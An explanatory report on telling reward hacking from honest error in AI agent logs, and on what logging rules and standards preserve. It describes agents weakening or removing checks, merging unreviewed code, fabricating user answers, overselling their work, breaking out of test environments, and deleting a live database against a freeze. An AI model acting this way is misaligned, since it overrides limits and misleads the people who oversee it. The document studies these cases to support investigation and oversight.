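Unlike people building a test set, a developer investigating an incident can't throw such runs away. If the only choices are mistake, reward hacking and subversion, a reader without the necessary evidence has to guess, and the guess will look the same as a well-supported verdict. The form should therefore include "undetermined", and ask readers who choose it to state what evidence would settle the question, so that they don't use it to avoid hard decisions. For the refund edit, a reader might write "undetermined: no copy of the three o'clock summary". The shop would then know to start saving its summaries.

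## Telling reward hacking from error in large collections of logs

A person reading one run can answer "undetermined" and ask for the missing summary. Nobody can read 10,000 runs that way, so researchers use programs and language models for most of the reading and have people check a sample. Each transcript gets a label such as "reward hacking" or "harmless". How well the label separates a hack from an honest error depends on the rule used to assign it.

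### How a transcript gets its label

Searching for keywords takes the least effort. To build MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of agent runs on software and research tasks, METR searched old runs for terms such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "fast path". It also looked into unusual scores and had models classify some transcripts.

Keyword searches of logs can miss many relevant cases. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, searched logs of hacking exercises for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found only a few, because models also refused in many other ways. A search for reward hacking can miss cases too, since an agent can rewrite a test without calling it a hack. It could also flag legitimate work, because an agent in a security exercise has good reason to write "exploit".

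A language model can judge meaning as well as wording. Researchers direct it with a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. Dubois and colleagues advise defining every category, with examples of what does and doesn't fit, and giving the model the intended solution when checking for cheating. They also ask the model to explain its reasoning before it gives a grade and to cite the passage it relies on, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

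People then label a sample of the same runs, ideally without seeing the grader's answers. The sample has to include runs that the grader passed so that people can find what it missed. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using runs that weren't used to refine the rubric.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, followed most of these steps on 8,600 real coding sessions. A model drafted the rubrics, and people rewrote them after reading sample runs. Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions. During refinement, whenever Opus 5 rated a case severe, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument for the agent and then decided whether the verdict should stand.

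### What MALT contains

MALT has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. In 103 of them, all reviewed by a person, a model tried unprompted to get round the limits of its task. People also confirmed 1,014 runs as harmless. Another 8,229 are only presumed harmless, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That is roughly 490 runs, nearly five times the number of known unprompted hacks, although the mislabelled runs could involve other behaviours too.

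In one of the clearest hacks, an agent was told to train a model "without training on hand-written responses", but it wrote its own answers and trained on them. Another agent, asked to make a training script run faster, skipped the training and linked to the original model as if that were the result. METR calls this cheating because the task plainly required training. To apply that label, the reviewer has to infer the limit from the purpose of the task.

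MALT also includes 1,505 runs in which METR instructed a model to misbehave, for example by sabotaging its own work. The models often mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, so METR had another model remove those mentions. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The edit makes sense in a collection for testing monitors, but it makes a model that was following instructions appear to have wanted to sabotage the task, while leaving every command it ran unchanged. A reviewer could discover the instruction only from the system prompt.

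The best monitors that METR tested caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. Seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacks, which usually show up in the code. It mattered much more for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A reviewer may therefore be able to find a hack without the reasoning, but this result doesn't show that they can explain the hack without it.

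If hacks are rare, most of the runs flagged by a monitor with those error rates will be harmless. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 runs contain a hack, and that a monitor catches 85% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless runs. It will flag 170 hacks and 490 harmless runs, so about three flags in four will be wrong. The 2% is only an illustration. METR warns against using MALT to estimate the true rate, because METR went looking for suspicious runs.

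### Which facts make a shortcut a hack

Reviewers usually start by looking for a stated constraint. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. The first step in Transluce's rubric for "monitor evasion", its term for weakening a check on one's own work, is to identify a check that applies. If none does, the behaviour doesn't count as evasion. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained detailed review rules for agents to break.

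Neither definition requires evidence that the agent noticed the constraint. AISI's label doesn't imply intent to deceive, so an agent that lost a rule when its context was compacted could still count as a cheat. The written reasoning sometimes shows that an agent knew the rule. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. More often, the models didn't discuss the action. Opus 4.7, which determines how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for that step.

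Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for examining the logs. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

It also matters whether the agent had a legitimate option. One criterion in Transluce's rubric for "overselling", meaning a report that makes the work sound better or more thoroughly checked than it is, is whether an accurate report was easy to give. For example, an agent that never ran the tests could have said so. If an agent passes over an easy honest option, inability to do the task is a less likely explanation. METR used similar evidence to judge a run in which an agent gave up on a task. The agent had used only 50.2% of its tokens, and other models and people had completed the task.

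Under Transluce's rubrics, an agent that discloses a gap in its final report hasn't oversold that part of its work. But an agent that switches off a check is still labeled as evading monitoring even if it reports doing so, because it has weakened the check. In both cases, a reviewer judging intent can treat disclosure as evidence against concealment, since an agent trying to hide a shortcut would seldom report it.

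Transluce also distinguishes gaming a test from repairing it, which means correcting a faulty test while leaving it able to catch real errors. After the refund edit, the test could no longer catch a $500 refund that went out without approval. Whether the edit was a repair depends on the shop's approval rule, which only the shop can confirm. If the rule covered refunds of "$500 or more", the agent had disabled the test, but if it covered only refunds "over $500", the agent had corrected a mistake. In either case, it had broken the ban on editing tests.

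### An unreviewed merge

In one transcript that Transluce describes, an agent had prepared changes to a project's infrastructure and opened a pull request, which asks for the changes to be merged into the main version of the code. The project required one approving review and a passing automated check before any merge. The agent told the user that the tests had passed and that it was merging. It then removed both requirements, merged the code and put the requirements back. The merge automatically deployed the code to a live test system.

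| Question | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| Was there a constraint? | Yes. The project's settings required a review and a passing check. |
| Did the agent know about it? | Yes. It removed exactly those two requirements, left the other protections alone, and described the step as dropping branch protection for the merge. |
| Did it have a legitimate route? | It could have asked the user for a review. The user had sent no message since the pull request opened. |
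| Did it disclose the act? | No. "Merging now" told the user about the merge but not about the missing review. |

The agent can't have overlooked the requirement, because it disabled that requirement by name. It might still have wrongly believed it had permission. Some users repeatedly let agents override such protections and then carry on with their work, which Transluce interprets as possible tacit consent. This transcript doesn't show the user doing so, and the agent didn't ask for permission.

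Transluce treats the restored settings as confirmation that the agent knew what they were for. That is reasonable, but the agent may have restored them either to hide what it had done or to leave the project protected. The evidence supports the conclusion that the agent knowingly took a shortcut to finish the job, which is reward hacking. A finding of deliberate subversion would need more evidence, such as reasoning about how to keep the user from noticing.

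Transluce contrasts this run with one in which an agent saved its work using an option that skips automatic checks. No check had blocked the agent, its reasoning didn't mention checks, and a person still had to approve the pull request. Skipping the checks counted as evasion under the rubric, but it looked like habit.

### "Tough call" and "severe"

Transluce's grader also flagged a case as a "tough call" when the arguments for and against the behaviour were about equally strong, or when its assessment changed along the way. It flagged a case as "severe" if the act was flagrant or had serious consequences.

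Neither flag records the agent's motive. "Tough call" covers only whether the behaviour occurred, so a case can be clear on that point while the intent remains undetermined. If an agent forces through an irreversible database change and openly reports it, the case is severe because of the consequences alone. Under the rubric, a genuine misunderstanding isn't severe, but it qualifies as one only if the agent had something to misunderstand, such as an ambiguous log line.

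That limit matters in a case where an agent had to interview its user about a product. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent's reasoning named a choice the user had supposedly made, and the agent later saved the choices as the user's decisions. Transluce calls this fabrication and rates it severe. The rating fairly reflects how badly the agent failed, because an empty reply can't justify a specific answer. It is weaker evidence that the agent lied, since the reasoning stated the choices as facts and gave no sign that the agent knew they were invented.

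Transluce applied both rubrics to SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, and to its own staff's sessions.

| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The two sets of sessions differ in their users, tasks and rules, so the gap between the rows doesn't show that one set of agents was more honest. But the top row is relevant to the refund case. If about a third of ordinary sessions contain a misleading report, leaving an edit out of a closing message is less unusual than it seems, and is weaker evidence of a bad motive.

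### Counting only what developers object to

Transluce's grader could find fault even if the user never complained. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, counted a misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. Both studies drew on SWE-chat. Transluce counts the unreviewed merge, which Tang and colleagues would leave out unless the developer later complained.

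The rule guards against a grader that imposes its own standards. A model first proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected almost half of them. In 42% of the rejected episodes, the model had mostly flagged conduct that the developer had shown no sign of minding. In another 36%, it had reported that the agent failed to do something that the agent may have done outside the logged conversation. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

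However, the rule misses many failures, because a developer may quietly undo bad work or fix a small error by hand. It also misses any deception that succeeds, since nobody objects to a shortcut they haven't noticed. In the refund case, a programmer who saw 213 passing tests and a note about a corrected typing error would have no reason to object, so the third story would not be counted. An agent that made an honest mistake and openly reported the edit would be more likely to draw an objection.

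Tang and colleagues also distinguish breaking an instruction from misreading an intention. One developer asked whether a page could be paginated, and the agent made it load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. The agent had chosen a plausible meaning of a vague request, and without a stated limit, a reviewer has little reason to suspect more than a mistake. Other agents marked tasks as done after the developer had told them to wait for explicit approval. Those instructions were clear, so a reviewer has to ask whether they were still in the agent's prompt and whether the agent chose to ignore them.

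The study usually can't distinguish reward hacking from error. Violations of a developer's constraints were the most common form of misalignment, at 38.3% of episodes. In 73.7% of these violations, the recorded cause was a failure to follow a clearly received instruction. This category covers cases with no more specific explanation, and it mostly restates what happened. The cause could not be determined in 26.9% of all episodes, and in 48.2% of episodes where the agent had misreported its own work. Two researchers who labelled the same 100 episodes chose the same cause only 65% of the time.

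The counts are more useful for finding patterns. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less frequent per developer message, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of what remained. A developer can use that to decide what to train or monitor. A reviewer can also use counts to set starting probabilities before opening a record. But a 2% rate can't establish intent in any particular run, so the reviewer still has to infer the motive from that run's own evidence or from rerunning it.

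### Faulty tasks and graders

An innocent agent can look like a cheat, or incompetent, if the task is broken. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle simulated customers under an airline's written policy. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, so an agent could fail by following it. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

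A grader with the wrong answer key would also misjudge conduct, treating an agent that followed its instructions as one that had not. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Either pattern is a good reason to check the task before blaming the agent.

Behavior on impossible tasks is harder to judge because the agent has no legitimate way to succeed. MALT includes a word-guessing game in which an agent's search found no word that fitted all the clues. The agent noted the conflict and guessed from some of the clues, and METR labels the run harmless. In one of AISI's hacking exercises, a configuration error had made the task unsolvable. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The configuration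 error doesn't excuse this, because the model could have stopped or reported that it was stuck.

AISI found that every model in this analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. The figures measure how often models broke the rules of these exercises. To learn how often they did so knowingly, a reviewer would have to check what the model had read in each flagged run and whether its task was solvable.

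### The Replit deletion

Incidents outside the laboratory often leave much less detailed records. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by chatting with an AI. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), it did so during a freeze meant to prevent changes to live systems.

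The public accounts rest mainly on Lemkin's posts and screenshots and on statements from Replit. They give good evidence of the constraint on the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the project's instruction file prohibited changes without explicit permission. The agent named the command it had run, `npm run db:push`. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data.

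These accounts don't include the agent's full prompt at the moment of the deletion, its reasoning just before the command, or the database log, so several explanations remain possible. SaaStr reports that the preview and live versions of the application used the same database, which Lemkin hadn't expected. The agent may have mistakenly thought it was rebuilding an empty test copy. It may also have lost track of the freeze, or remembered it and gone ahead, which would be closer to recklessness. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that Lemkin had already accused the agent of inventing data and lying about test results. Those complaints make a shortcut more plausible, but they don't establish why the agent ran this command.

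Many people based their explanation on the agent's apology, in which it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The order of the conversation gives reason to doubt that explanation. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reports that the agent first said the database appeared empty and that "something happened" to clear it. Lemkin then asked whether it had deleted everything "without permission during a code and action freeze", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent agreed in almost the same words, then listed its faults.

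An agent can't look back on its state of mind as a person might. If its earlier reasoning is no longer in the prompt, it has to work out its motive from the conversation, as an outsider would. An apology for panicking is about as likely after an honest mistake as after a reckless act, so it barely helps a reviewer tell them apart. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent until it admitted fault. Goedecke argues that such admissions push a model towards playing an incompetent assistant and make further errors more likely. He offers no experiment to support this, but the pressure alone weakens the confession as evidence.

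The agent was also wrong about facts that were easier to check than its motives. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin suspected that the agent had made up its answer or didn't know about the option. If the agent was lying, it is hard to see why, because its answer made the damage look worse than it was.

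The agent said it panicked when it saw an empty database, but at that point it had not yet run the command it blamed for emptying the database. The agent may have first queried the wrong place, or the data may already have been gone. A timestamped database log could settle this. The useful parts of the confession are the details a reviewer can check against such a log, like the name of the command.

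In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder who posts as lifeof_jer describes a later case in which a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted his company's database and its backups in nine seconds. When asked to explain, the agent gave a similar confession, listing the safety rules it had broken, but this doesn't show that it had considered them before the deletion.

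Masad promised a post-mortem, and Replit began separating development databases from live ones within days. That change would have protected Lemkin's data whether the agent had misunderstood the database, forgotten the freeze or ignored it.

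## What incident frameworks, laws and logging standards require to be kept

The public accounts of the Replit deletion don't include the agent's full prompt, its reasoning or the database log. An investigator can get such records only if somebody kept them, and what companies keep depends partly on the law, technical standards and the default settings of their logging software. Most of these rules and defaults concern events, and very few call for evidence of why an agent acted.

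### Matching records to causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and work out which records would reveal each one. They adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes that can run from a company's practices to one person's error.

The framework divides the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors stay the same from run to run and include the agent's training data, system prompt and scaffolding (the software that assembles its prompts and runs its tools). Contextual factors are specific to one run, such as a vague instruction, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page containing planted commands. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent uses its inputs.

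There are four types of cognitive error. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription involves, choose to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or carry out a sound plan without handling errors. "Cognitive" here refers to visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

| Record | Causes it can help to identify |
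|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation and change logs | System |
| User prompts, outside information such as web pages, and details of the tools | Contextual |
| Written reasoning, responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | All three |
| Exact settings and access to the model | All three, mainly by letting an investigator reconstruct the incident |

This mapping understates the value of prompts. It links them only to system and contextual factors, but a reviewer can't tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction without knowing the instruction.

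The framework also only partly separates the three explanations for the refund edit. If compaction dropped the ban, the cause was a fault in the scaffolding. Reward hacking and deliberate subversion would both count as bad decisions about which goal to pursue. Grouping them is reasonable for finding what to repair, but a reviewer judging intent has to tell them apart.

EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They conclude that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, and the model's reasoning about the instructions.

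### What to report and what to hold for investigators

Much of this material is too sensitive to include in every incident report. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should contain from what developers and the companies that deploy their agents should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Subject | In the report | Held for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A redacted log, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Every input and output of the model and the scaffolding, with timestamps and identifiers |
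| System | The exact version, public documentation, and settings such as the random seed | Training details, change logs and, in severe cases, access to the model itself |
| Tools | Their names, versions and access requirements, and what they let the agent do | What the agent tried to do with them, what they returned, how it got access, and their state before, during and after use |

How an agent got access matters for judging intent, because using its user's password is different from using one it found or opening its own account. The state of the agent's tools also matters, because the prompt may not include it. For example, browser screenshots may not show that the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

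The division works only if the detailed records still exist when an investigator asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that a company can extend when it needs to investigate, and longer storage for riskier work, such as shopping with a user's account. Longer storage for risky work matters more, because a company can't extend the storage period for a record it has already deleted.

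### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act would make some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Four of its articles bear most directly on the action record:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.
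- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26** places the same minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system.
- **Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days, and to investigate them. A provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

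Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider chooses which events to log, within the purposes Article 12 sets. The Act does not explicitly require logs of prompts, tool results or reasoning.

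None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026, days before most were due to take effect. The table shows their status at the end of 2026.

| Duty | Position |
|---|---|
| Automatic logs and their retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
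| Serious-incident reports for high-risk systems (Article 73) | Not itself postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system are |
| Serious-incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | In force since August 2025, and enforceable since August 2026 |

Article 73's reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until December 2027, because a provider can hardly be bound to report on a high-risk system before the rules that classify it apply. Article 73 itself lies outside the postponed chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable.

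Guidance on Article 73 is also incomplete. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and the Future of Privacy Forum reported in its account of the Omnibus that the final version had not appeared.

Under the Omnibus, high-risk systems already on the market when the logging rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The rules probably wouldn't cover the refund agent either, because writing code for a shop is not one of the listed high-risk uses.

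### Reporting causes under the code of practice

The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and they come closer to requiring reasons. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these models, whose providers have a separate duty under Article 55. Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), explains how signatories should investigate and report serious incidents.

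A signatory has to report the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and how the signatory responded. It also has to provide a root cause analysis that describes the model output that led to the incident and explains why the model produced it, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed. If the signatory lacks some of this information, it has to record the gap in its report.

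These requirements cover causes more clearly than motives. If an agent deletes a customer's records after context compaction drops the instruction not to touch them, a proper analysis should identify the lost instruction as a contributing factor. But a company could list every such factor without judging whether the model knowingly took a risk. Anthropic's first review of its models' intrusions found real contributing factors, and the company only later concluded that they did not fully explain the models' conduct.

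The code's glossary lists legible reasoning traces as one way to make model evaluation results trustworthy. The list of information for incident reports does not include them, although a company may need the model's reasoning to do a good root cause analysis.

The deadlines leave some time for the company to change its judgement. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harms. This report doesn't have to include the root cause analysis. The company then updates its account at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so a quick fix shortens the time the company has to work out why the model acted as it did.

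Signatories keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years. This does not oblige them to keep every transcript before an incident occurs. However, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's view that providers need to track and document relevant information in advance, because early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of it.

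The duty also covers only serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An edited refund test would almost certainly not be serious enough to report unless it led to much greater harm.

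The Commission can ask companies for more information than they volunteer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has requested further information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents, including reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models began on that date. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over certain systems built on such models. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these include inspections, compulsory requests for information, and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements. Such powers can expose a record that a company has withheld, but they don't help if the company never made one.

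### What agent software records by default

Developers often decide what to log by adopting a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes widely used conventions for how programs report their activity, including a set for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming each span, the entry for a single call to a model, after the operation and the requested model. *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry, says the conventions also cover token counts, durations, outcomes and agent operations such as running a tool.

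Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, recording the content of a conversation is optional. Developers have to switch on the entry that holds the details of a model call, including its chat history. That entry must include the name of the operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. An older version, *Gen AI events*, recommends against recording user input and model output by default because this material can be sensitive, prompts can be very long, and sending large amounts of data can slow an application down.

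Tool results are usually part of the same optional content. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* describes a field for the chat history given to the model, and its example includes a tool call. Since an agent's program adds each tool result to the next prompt, a developer who doesn't log the chat history loses the results too, unless another part of the software saves them. Written reasoning, where the provider supplies it, is also optional because it is part of the model's output.

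With the default settings, a log of the refund run might show that the agent called a model at 16:46, used 90,000 tokens and ran a file-editing tool without errors. A reviewer would learn even less from this than from the original list of commands, which named the file. If the developer had turned on content capture, the log could include the prompt from just before the edit, and the reviewer could check whether it still contained the ban.

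The conventions are still in development, so these defaults may change. They mainly help developers find faults and control costs, for which token counts and error types are often enough.

### The unfinished international standard

A draft international standard for logging events in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970 (2025), could give companies a more complete list. It specifies what should trigger an entry, what information the entry should contain, and who may read it. The triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and human interventions.

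There is no separate trigger for an agent exceeding its instructions, so a log built on these categories might record the refund edit as the outcome of a user request without marking it as a breach. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. Since triggers work only for events that somebody expected, this is a good reason to keep the whole transcript of an agent's run.

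ISO/IEC's logging standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, was nearly finished in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still open for comment. The ISO/IEC standard was still listed as a final draft in September. According to VDE, a German standards and technology association, the European standard covers how to implement logging, how to choose events through risk management, and what deployers need to monitor. It refers to the ISO/IEC standard for further help.

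The European standard is meant to support the AI Act. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Its final wording could therefore affect what logs contain more than Article 12, which is very general.

### Comparing the rules with what a verdict needs

A reviewer judging intent needs to know what the agent had been told, what it saw, how it reasoned, what else it could have done, what state its environment was in, and what it disclosed. The table compares three of the schemes on these points. It omits the AI Act because Article 12 specifies none of these points for ordinary high-risk systems.

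| Fact | Ezell and colleagues | Code of practice, after a serious incident | OpenTelemetry defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and scope | Keep all prompts | Include the inputs that contributed | Not recorded |
| What the agent saw | Keep outside information and tool results | Include the inputs that contributed | Not recorded |
| Reasoning | Keep the model's reasoning traces | No separate requirement | Not recorded |
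| Alternatives | Keep details of what each tool allowed | No separate requirement | Not recorded |
| Environment state | Keep each tool's state before, during and after use | No separate requirement | Errors only |
| Disclosure | Keep the agent's final outputs | Describe the outputs that led to the incident | Not recorded |

The proposal by Ezell and colleagues comes closest to what a reviewer needs, but it is not binding, and its list has no separate entry for authorisation. A complete prompt shows what the user wrote, but permission can also come from a contract, a project's settings or a conversation the agent never saw. A reviewer of the Opus 4.7 intrusion, for example, had to ask the organisers whether the agent had permission. It would help to add a list, written before the run, of the systems the agent may touch and the person who approved each one.

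An agent's alternatives are also hard to recover. A list of tools would show that Anthropic's research model had no command for ending an impossible exercise, but not which plans the model considered and rejected. Those plans appear only in the model's reasoning, if it wrote them down.

The code's wording on outputs could let a company leave out evidence of an agent's intent. If an agent deletes a database and then falsely reports that the data was already missing, the report did not cause the deletion, so the company could omit it from its root cause analysis, although it may be the best evidence of concealment. The company could also omit an honest report, which would count in the agent's favour.

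### Privacy, secrecy and storage

Companies often have the strongest reasons not to keep or share the records that are most useful for judging intent. Prompts and tool results can contain names, passwords and medical details. They can also include data about people who never used the agent, as when Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user records. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amended Act, includes the clause that keeps EU data-protection law in force alongside it. The Act's logging duties therefore don't entitle a company to store everything.

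Redaction protects people but can remove evidence. In Anthropic's reruns, replacing one company's name changed what the research model did, so a transcript with every name removed might be useless for some tests. A company could give most reviewers a redacted copy and keep the original encrypted, with a log of everyone who opens it. It could delete the original after a fixed period unless somebody had started an investigation.

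The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months is shorter than the time Anthropic took to find its fourth intrusion, and much shorter than the five years the AI Office has to impose fines under its new powers. Keeping every transcript for five years would cover both periods but expose far more people if somebody stole the archive. It makes more sense to vary the period with what an agent could do, keeping records of runs with internet access or live credentials longer than records of runs in a sealed folder.

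Storage is a smaller obstacle than it appears, at least for text. Each prompt repeats the one before it, so saving every prompt in full stores the same words again and again. If a run has n calls and each adds k tokens, the total is

```
k × (1 + 2 + … + n)  =  k × n(n + 1) / 2
```

If an agent makes 400 calls and each adds 500 tokens, the final prompt contains 200,000 tokens, but saving the full prompt at every call stores about 40 million. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 160 megabytes instead of 0.8. A program can avoid the repetition by saving each addition once, along with every compaction summary and where it replaced the earlier text, so that a reviewer can rebuild any prompt exactly. Videos and copies of whole disks take far more space, so a company may want to save those only before risky steps.

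Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because scaffolding code, system prompts and full reasoning can all be valuable to competitors. A provider may give the deployer only a summary of the reasoning, so the deployer can't log the full version. The summary can also mislead, as it did when a summarising model added refusals to the transcripts that UK AISI reviewed. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues propose on-site access or special interfaces through which investigators could examine a model without taking copies away. The provider would have to keep the full reasoning long enough for investigators to examine it, with an identifier that links it to the deployer's log.

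If only the developer and a regulator can see the evidence, outsiders have to trust their verdict. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may also lack the technical expertise to analyse an incident in depth. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends. Either would help outsiders spot patterns but would rarely let them check a judgement about one run.

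### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A complete record is of little use if the agent could have changed it. The refund agent could edit files in the shop's project folder, so it could also edit a log kept there. The program that writes the log should run under a separate account, on a separate machine or at the provider, and the agent should have no credentials for it.

Different systems record different parts of an agent's run. The provider's server can log the prompts and the model's replies, but not what a scheduled job does an hour later. The operating system can record that job, and a network gateway can record where it connects. A reviewer can compare these records if all three systems use the same run identifier and accurate clocks. If a file changed without a matching tool call, a background program or a person working on the same machine might have changed it, or the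 transcript might have a gap.

These records still need protection from people, including employees of a company that might prefer a milder account of an incident. One method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. Each link in the chain combines the fingerprint of a new entry with the previous link:

```
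c_i  =  h( r_i , e_i )
H_i  =  h( H_(i−1) , c_i )
```

Here h is the hash function, e_i is the entry, r_i is a random string stored beside it, and H_i is the new link. If someone later changes the entry for 16:47:15, its hash changes, and so does every link after it.

Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the links and hide the change. The company therefore has to regularly send the latest link to someone else, such as an auditor. A rewritten chain would no longer match the auditor's copy. Entries added since the last link was sent can still be changed without detection, so sending a link every minute leaves far fewer entries at risk than sending one every week.

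The random string lets the company delete personal data without breaking the chain. The company erases the entry and its string but keeps the fingerprint c_i, which is enough to check the later links. A reviewer can still see that an entry existed and that somebody removed it. Without the random string, an outsider could guess a short entry, such as a name, by hashing likely candidates until one matched.

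A hash chain can show that nobody altered an entry after the auditor received a later link, but not that the logging program captured everything or that an entry was true when it was logged. For example, a perfect chain would have preserved the false statement about internet access in Anthropic's prompts.

The same is true of an agent's explanation. Suppose the shop has an intact record in which the refund agent says its edit fixed a typo. The chain proves that the agent wrote this and that nobody changed it later. A saved copy of the altered line, together with the shop's approval rule, could prove that the test had been right and the explanation was false, but neither this evidence nor the chain would show whether the agent believed its explanation.
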